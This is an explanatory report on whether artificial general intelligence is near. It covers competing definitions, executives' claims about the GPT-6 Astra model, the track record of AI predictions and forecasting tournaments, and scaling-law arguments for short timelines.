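# Is artificial general intelligence near, and how far does fundraising shape the claim that it is?

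## What is artificial general intelligence, and who says it is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology that was soon forgotten. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in the early 2000s for systems that could handle many kinds of problem, unlike the single-task programs common at the time. DeepMind made AGI a business goal in 2010, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made it a mission in 2015, according to Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (2026). Researchers still do not agree on what would count as achieving it.

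On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. That same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was Alex Heath's guest on the Sources podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" (quoted in Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

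The two executives disagreed less than this suggests. At a preview of Astra for customers, Altman said he expected it to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026). Brockman hedged too. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal force). He described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI is not officially calling Astra AGI, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted. The boldest claim at the launch was therefore one executive's opinion, and he had called the term "gray, fuzzy" in the same briefing.

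### How the models work, and why they need so much money

Astra is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. A neural network is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers feed the network books, websites and computer code. The network predicts the next fragment of each passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. After trillions of corrections, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires learning a good deal about grammar, facts and methods. Further training then makes the network useful, partly through examples of good answers supplied by people. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to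 high grades. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to large-scale pretraining combined with reinforcement learning.

The finished model generates its answer one fragment of text at a time, running the network once for each fragment. Recent models also work through a problem at length before they reply, which usually improves the answer but always makes it more expensive.

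An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. It runs inside software called a harness, which shows the model a screen or a file, carries out the click or command the model chooses, and feeds back the result, repeating this until the job ends. Astra can operate browsers, spreadsheets and engineering programs in this way. According to Franzen, Brockman argues that this matters because programmers have spent years building connectors between AI and other software, when that software already has an interface for a general-purpose intelligence, the one people use.

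Compute is the computing power used to train AI models, reply to customers, and run the experiments in which researchers test ideas before a large training run. OpenAI pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that dominate AI work, at its Stargate site in Texas.

A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) must pay for chips, buildings and electricity long before the resulting model earns anything, and by then a larger training run is due. OpenAI has been spending more than it takes in, and outside investors and partners cover the gap. In an interview of 23 August 2026, Altman said that building computing capacity was fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). He had said in a July 2026 podcast that even a modest margin on enormous sales of AI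 services would pay for training, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Sales on that scale do not exist yet, so anyone who funds a lab today is betting on what its future models will be able to do. This makes the term AGI more important financially than most scientific terms.

### What the definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system qualifies by its output on the labour market, regardless of how it thinks. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age in September 2026 that economic value depends on wages, regulation, institutions and whatever a society chooses to reward, so the threshold contains a value judgement. Its scope is also unclear. Togelius (2025), seeking the most defensible "economic definition",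 left out tasks that require physical manipulation, tasks nobody has worked out how to sell, and activities that do not break down into tasks at all. The charter does not exclude any of these. OpenAI also uses a looser definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded by asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with which tools.

Google DeepMind, as DeepMind became after its merger with Google's other AI group, has published two schemes. In *Levels of AGI* (2023) Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues treated AGI as a matter of degree. Their grid separates narrow systems from general ones, which must cope with a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and then grades performance against people:

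- emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- superhuman: better than everyone

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on a grid of performance and generality, and it rated that year's chatbots as "emerging AGI". Because the grid has several levels, nobody needs to argue about a single threshold for AGI, but nearly every developer can claim to have reached one of the levels.

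DeepMind's March 2026 paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Legg co-wrote, is much stricter. It lists ten cognitive faculties, including perception, reasoning, memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. Kahn explains that a system would have to reach the human median in all ten, so excelling in one faculty could not make up for a deficit in another.

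Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a similar definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They also use ten domains, taken from the best-supported psychological model of human abilities. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system can earn partial credit, but it must score all 100 points to count as AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

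François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns something new, and that no test of accumulated knowledge measures it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Another test, from the podcaster Lex Fridman, has no research programme behind it but produced the most headlines. In March 2026 he asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to be worth a billion dollars. Fridman suggested five to twenty years. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

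Some researchers would reject all of these definitions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Science Friday that the term wrongly implies that humans have general intelligence, when human abilities are suited to the particular environments people live in. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, keeps the concept but doubts that a single test for it can ever exist, because the intelligence is supposed to be general.

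### One model, several verdicts

Holding a single model fixed shows how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Take Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026.

Astra probably does not meet the charter's definition, though that depends on what counts as "work". In *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI advertised that "anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you", but its own measurements were more modest. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of multi-step tasks in ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's launch post. Astra was much faster but only somewhat more successful, and it still missed more than a quarter of the marks. A great deal of paid work also happens away from a computer. Someone who restricts the charter to computer work, as Togelius would, can at least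 argue that Astra qualifies. Even then, the evidence was thin at launch. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on "proto-AGI" because nothing public showed superiority at most economically valuable work.

Under OpenAI's looser definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", Brockman can say that it has arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I think we're there." No measurement could show him to be wrong, which is more a weakness in the definition than evidence for Astra.

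Astra almost certainly counts as AGI of some grade on the 2023 grid, since much weaker chatbots did, though which grade is open to argument. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which looks like expert performance or better. But a general system's grade depends on how it performs on most tasks, and Morris and colleagues never settled on a list of tasks.

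By contrast, Astra has not been shown to meet DeepMind's stricter framework. Kahn wrote in March 2026 that the models of the time trailed even average people in learning from experience, long-term memory and understanding social situations, and one such gap is enough to fail. Astra came out half a year later and may have narrowed some of these gaps, but good tests were scarce. When DeepMind published the framework, it offered $200,000 in prizes to outsiders who could build better evaluations for the five faculties where existing ones were weakest.

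The Hendrycks scoring does not count much of what has impressed people since. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so later mathematical feats cannot raise the score. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a model that still forgets each user overnight cannot score above 90%, even if it proves famous conjectures.

ARC-AGI-3, the current version of Chollet's test, is the closest to being passed. It consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down and carry forward. In a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's reasoning between steps, the best score was 99.9%. Astra also needed fewer actions there than the median human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize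 had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra looks worse on cost, since that run cost about $17,000 and ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

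By November, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score no longer set it apart. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, so if a high score on this test were sufficient for AGI, all three companies would have it.

Six months before Astra existed, Huang had already said that AI met Fridman's billion-dollar-company test. He read the test generously, since the company would not have to keep its value ("you didn't say forever"). Later in the same conversation, he put the odds that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at "zero percent". No actual company, with accounts to inspect, has yet met the test.

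### Who says what

People change both their positions on AGI and the words they use for it, and Altman is the clearest example. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". By August 2025 he was saying that the term was not useful, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In December 2025 he suggested on the Big Technology podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In 龙's summary, he said in July 2026 that AGI was "very close" and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. Later that month Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI progress outruns human foresight. It is hard to find one definition that fits all of these statements, because AGI that might already have arrived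 in December would not normally still be approaching in July.

Brockman's view has moved more consistently in one direction. In the spring of 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were "going to go to AGI", and by September he thought AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had reached the same conclusion a month earlier in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026).

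The heads of other labs gave their timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive) in early 2026: Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Mustafa Suleyman in an interview with the Financial Times. Two well-known sceptics restated their views in December 2025, Yann LeCun on a podcast and Gary Marcus in a newsletter. All six spoke before Astra, and any of them may have changed their views since.

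| Speaker and role | Date | What the speaker means by AGI | Position | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | 3 Sept 2026 | Systems generally smarter than humans; a "fuzzy" idea | Personally believes it is here | Constantin; Siegler |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | 1–2 Sept 2026 | Poorly defined; inventing things that matter is "AGI-like" | Models "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" | Information Age; Axios |
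| Joshua Achiam, chief futurist of OpenAI | 4 Aug 2026 | A threshold society can cross without noticing | May already be behind us | Achiam and Jaffee |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | March and 7 Sept 2026 | In March, Fridman's billion-dollar company; in September, none given | Achieved in March; "has arrived" with Astra in September | Kahn; Information Age |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and its AI division | Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any single human | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Davos |
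| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Jan 2026 | Prefers "powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Possibly one to two years off, possibly much longer | *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | Feb 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | 12 to 18 months | Financial Times |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Jan 2026 | All the cognitive abilities that humans have | About a 50% chance by 2030 | Davos |
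| Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize | Sept 2026 | Learning any skill as efficiently as a human | Evidence lacking so far | The Next Web |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | 7 Sept 2026 | Matching all human cognitive abilities | Would be "amazed" if Astra did | Information Age |
| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | 7 Sept 2026 | No definition stable enough to judge by | Not achieved, on the public evidence | Information Age |
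| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Dec 2025 | Flexible, general intelligence as resourceful and reliable as a person's | Not in 2026 or 2027 | Newsletter |
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist of Meta | Dec 2025 | Rejects the idea: human intelligence is itself specialised | Language models will not lead to human-level AI | Podcast |

Several of these people's views are compatible. Walsh expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, and Brockman could accept that and still think Astra is generally smarter than humans. Musk and Suleyman set different thresholds, and one could be reached years before the other. The real conflicts are between people who share a definition or something close to it. Hassabis and Walsh both require AGI to cover the full range of human cognition, and an even chance of reaching that by 2030 is a serious claim. Superintelligence,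 meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, is a higher bar than AGI, though public discussion often blurs the two.

### Whether it is true, and why they say it

Much of the quarrel over Astra was about motive. Siegler wrote on launch day that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman lost nothing by using it to OpenAI's advantage. Johnson called the excitement misleading because people moved too quickly from scores on particular tests to talk of an era. Either could be right without the other, since Siegler was writing about why Brockman spoke and Johnson about whether the evidence supported him.

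OpenAI published an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, using the harness that suits its own model. It had an obvious interest in the higher number, but the number was correct. ARC Prize, which does not sell models, reported the same result in its own table. Other figures in the launch post were less reliable. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, was first listed as 4.2%, then as 2%, then as 4.2% again. The changes might have been due to haste or salesmanship, but neither would affect Astra's abilities.

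Hype, meaning public claims stronger than the speaker's evidence supports, can be sincere. Someone who has spent a decade and a great deal of other people's money on AGI may overstate how near it is while believing what they say. They may also turn out to be right about the date, though earlier forecasts in this field give some reason for caution. Tests of current systems, the record of past predictions, and the expectations of forecasters and markets bear on whether AGI is near. Judging the motive requires looking at contracts, the documents companies file before they sell shares, and whether the same executives speak differently when they are legally accountable for what they say.

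## How accurate have past predictions been?

Researchers have been forecasting human-level machines since the 1950s. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first programs that could prove theorems, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 39 years later, in 1997. In 1965 Simon forecast that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. All four predictions missed their deadlines, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026),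 an anonymous website.

Researchers were similarly optimistic when they asked for funding. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten researchers for a summer. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the workshop as one of five famous cases. In the decade after the workshop, the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, became the main American funder of AI research.

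In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that no part of it had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities to search grows so fast that methods that solve small puzzles fail on realistic problems. Britain then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA cut its AI grants in the same period, partly because Congress now wanted it to fund work with a direct military use. Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, later said that exaggeration was also to blame for the cuts. He recalled that researchers had promised DARPA too much, fallen short, and then felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more.

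### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Famous failures are a biased sample of past predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader sample of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute gathered by searching the literature back to 1950. Ninety-five of these gave a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities.

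Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the named year if a forecaster gave it 50% likelihood, and the median for a group of experts. Some people had predicted a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human level, and he kept their dates without adjustment. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

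The resulting dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, which accounted for 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation, that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work look important but too distant for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong within a career.

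They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive towards the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of that date, so the data did not support the idea.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts forecast no differently from non-experts, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecast relied on an expert's intuition, without further reasons. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as both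 experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of forecasts put AGI 10 to 25 years ahead, twice the 27% among other AI researchers. The share was 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else, though the groups are small.

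The cluster of predictions around twenty years may partly reflect who chooses to publish. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, has suggested that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to make public predictions about it. The cluster also doesn't show that the later forecasts in it are wrong. A 2010 forecast that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years gives a date between 2026 and 2035, so it could still be correct even though similar forecasts from the 1960s failed.

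### Musk, Hinton and Altman

Elon Musk has given much shorter deadlines. In an interview on X in April 2024, he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). A month later, a Google product manager asked him how long until AGI, and he answered "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). That put the deadline at the end of 2025, and he missed it by almost any interpretation. GPT-5, released that August, earned little more than half of the points that Hendrycks and his co-authors require for AGI.

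On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared this with Musk's earlier statement and accused him of quietly moving the date back. That is mostly fair, although the newer claim leaves out physical work but requires superhuman performance at everything else. Nearly 29 months passed between the two statements and the deadline moved by 24, so the predicted wait shrank only from about 21 months to 16. Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reported that within weeks Musk was saying the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

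How badly Musk's 2024 forecast failed depends on what "smarter" means. Anyone who agrees with Greg Brockman that AI was generally smarter than humans by September 2026 could say that Musk was only about eight months off. To bet on his forecast, Musk would have had to agree to a test in advance. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise it to $10 million (as Marcus described in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*), but Musk never replied.

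Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. By 2021 it had not replaced them. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, marks the forecast as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It cites a rise in the number of US radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and a continuing shortage. Those figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they test his claim about ability less directly, since a program could become better at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring radiologists for the rest of the job.

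Sam Altman's forecast was vaguer. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that during 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as another miss, which seems harsh. Programmers were using agents at work before the year ended, so the part about the first agents arguably came true. The part about company output looks weaker, but it is hard to prove wrong because Altman said only that it "may" happen and didn't define "materially".

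### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* includes this forecast in its review of the year. A class handout from Stanford University (2025) also quotes him as saying that AI would write "essentially all of the code" within 12 months, or by March 2026.

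Amodei named no company, so the natural reading is that he meant code in general, and on that reading he was badly wrong. According to the same handout, Google's chief executive had recently said that AI's share of the code there was 25%. Even at Google, one of the companies best placed to use AI, that share would have had to more than triple in half a year, and most programmers work for employers that adopt new tools far more slowly.

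According to *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), published on the anonymous site Intelligibberish, Amodei said in September 2025 that his prediction had been about Anthropic's own code. News reports that March had treated it as a forecast about the industry, and nothing in his original wording limited it to Anthropic. The narrower claim is still worth testing, because it would show whether he understood what was happening inside his own company.

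In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September, a year after the latest date Amodei had given for his first prediction. The share may have passed 90% some months earlier, so the prediction came true up to a year late at Anthropic and was much less accurate for everyone else. Whether "essentially all" has come true even at Anthropic depends on how close to 100% the share must be.

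The word "writing" poses a further difficulty, because an engineer who directs an agent and reviews its output may type almost nothing and still do much of the work. Intelligibberish recounts a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. They spent less time writing code and more time checking the AI's output and rewording their requests. AI's share of the code can therefore rise well before anyone saves any time.

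Amodei was right that AI would write a growing share of code, but it took longer than he predicted. Someone who replied in March 2025 that AI would not write most of a serious software company's code within two years would have been further off.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptical forecasts attract less ridicule when they fail, partly because fewer people write them down with a date. Forecasting tournaments help because the organisers record everyone's probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant subjects and others "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their estimates with the outcomes of four AI questions. The percentages are the probabilities they gave to what then happened.

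| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. A good forecaster will sometimes give a 2% chance to something that happens, and the four questions are not independent, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. But the errors all run in the same direction. The same forecasters expected far too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain them.

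Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found that scores on tests such as MATH were at the far optimistic end of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought plausible, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The AI experts adjusted their forecasts and did better in the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

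By 2025, at least one group's forecasts had caught up with AI progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts for the end of that year by 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were somewhat too high on a coding test (they predicted 88%, and the result was about 81%) and much too low on a hacking test (they predicted 62%, and the result was 82%).

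The forecasters' largest error was in predicting the combined annual sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. They expected $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their estimate was too low even though they were an unusually bullish group, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later.

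Progress in mathematics has since been a more striking surprise. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2030. Both groups gave a median of about 20%, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

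Almost nobody expected the Riemann proof so soon. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the projected date was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 shortly before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users leave old forecasts in place, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates. Claude was no better at forecasting its own work, and put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

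Demis Hassabis came much closer when he said early in 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which points to the middle of 2026. A rival solved Navier–Stokes within a few months of that date. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, had wondered whether the remark was hyperbole, but he gave it weight and put the probability for 2030 at 40%, about double the median. Forecasters who dismissed the executive's statement as salesmanship would have been less accurate in this case. Some predictions on the same subject were too optimistic, however. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025, and none did.

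The sceptic Gary Marcus has a better record than his critics tend to allow. He forecast that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of a set of tasks he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct. In September 2026, his own count of tasks solved was about zero. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that a real AGI would not have needed Alpöge to guide it for months. Alpöge gives Claude more credit, writing that it "far outpaced" him near the end, but he also says he set the direction himself.

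In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is more critical of sceptics in general. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved a Millennium problem. He now hears people insist that nobody ever doubted AI could do it. Aaronson names no one, and a recollection is weaker evidence than a dated forecast. But people seldom record casual dismissals, so a tally of published forecasts will miss many of the sceptics' errors.

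### How far to trust a scorecard

Hit rates depend heavily on who chooses the forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions contains no successes, because it lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open. AI Forecast Ledger, which picks "the loudest public predictions", had settled five by September 2026 and counted one as a hit, the Olympiad gold medal. The annual State of AI Report scores much better, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Its forecasts cover only the year ahead, and the people who write them also grade them. Readers can't use any of these hit rates to estimate how likely a chief executive's next prediction about AGI is to be right.

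Formal rules leave less room for argument, but they can produce odd results. The Clay institute recognises a solution only after it has been published for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The panel's question used this standard, so the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI produced solutions in 2026. Mayland, who had read the rules, gave a 2% probability for 2027 and will score almost perfectly on that question.

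People who put an early date on AGI, from Simon to Musk, have so far been too optimistic, while panels asked about specific results have more often been too cautious. But the early dates came largely from people building AI who volunteered a forecast in public, whereas the panels were made up of people whom researchers asked for probabilities. It would be a mistake to correct every AGI date by the same number of years, or to assume that faster-than-expected progress on tests will carry over to everything people do.

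Across the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they expected AI and other threats to be by 2100. The most accurate participants disagreed about the distant future about as much as everyone else. These results offer little support for relying on good short-range forecasters for longer-term predictions.

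## What is the case that AGI is only a few years away?

Most arguments for an early date extend a measured trend, so they don't depend on trusting any particular forecaster. They usually take this form:

1. Developers are rapidly increasing the inputs to AI: compute, data and better training methods.
2. The measured ability of AI systems rises with those inputs.
3. The rise will continue for several more years.
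4. The measurements track general ability, including the ability to do real jobs.

If all four premises hold, AI will match people at most intellectual tasks within a few years. The first two have strong support. The third is plausible for a year or two but harder to defend beyond that. Most of the serious disagreement is about the fourth.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.8 a year, so the two trends together were equivalent to more than ten times as much compute each year. Both estimates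 describe the years up to 2024, and shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow the growth.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured relation between a model's prediction error, called loss, and the compute and data used to train it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate loss. A researcher gives the model the start of a text, looks up the probability it assigned to the fragment that came next, and repeats this through the whole text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero.

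In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the compute used in training:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the compute, assuming developers choose a sensible model size and amount of data for it, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^–0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A model with a loss of 3.00 would improve to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Over that range, the probability it typically gives to the correct fragment rises from 5% to 12%.

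DeepMind researchers added a minimum error to the formula in 2022, because no one could predict all text perfectly, however much they knew. The closer a model gets to that minimum, the less each extra unit of compute reduces its error.

The formula made large training runs a more predictable investment, since a lab could forecast a big model's loss from the losses of small ones. It also shows how expensive progress from compute alone is. Whether an 11% reduction in loss is worth a tenfold increase in cost depends on what the better predictor can do, which the formula does not predict. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

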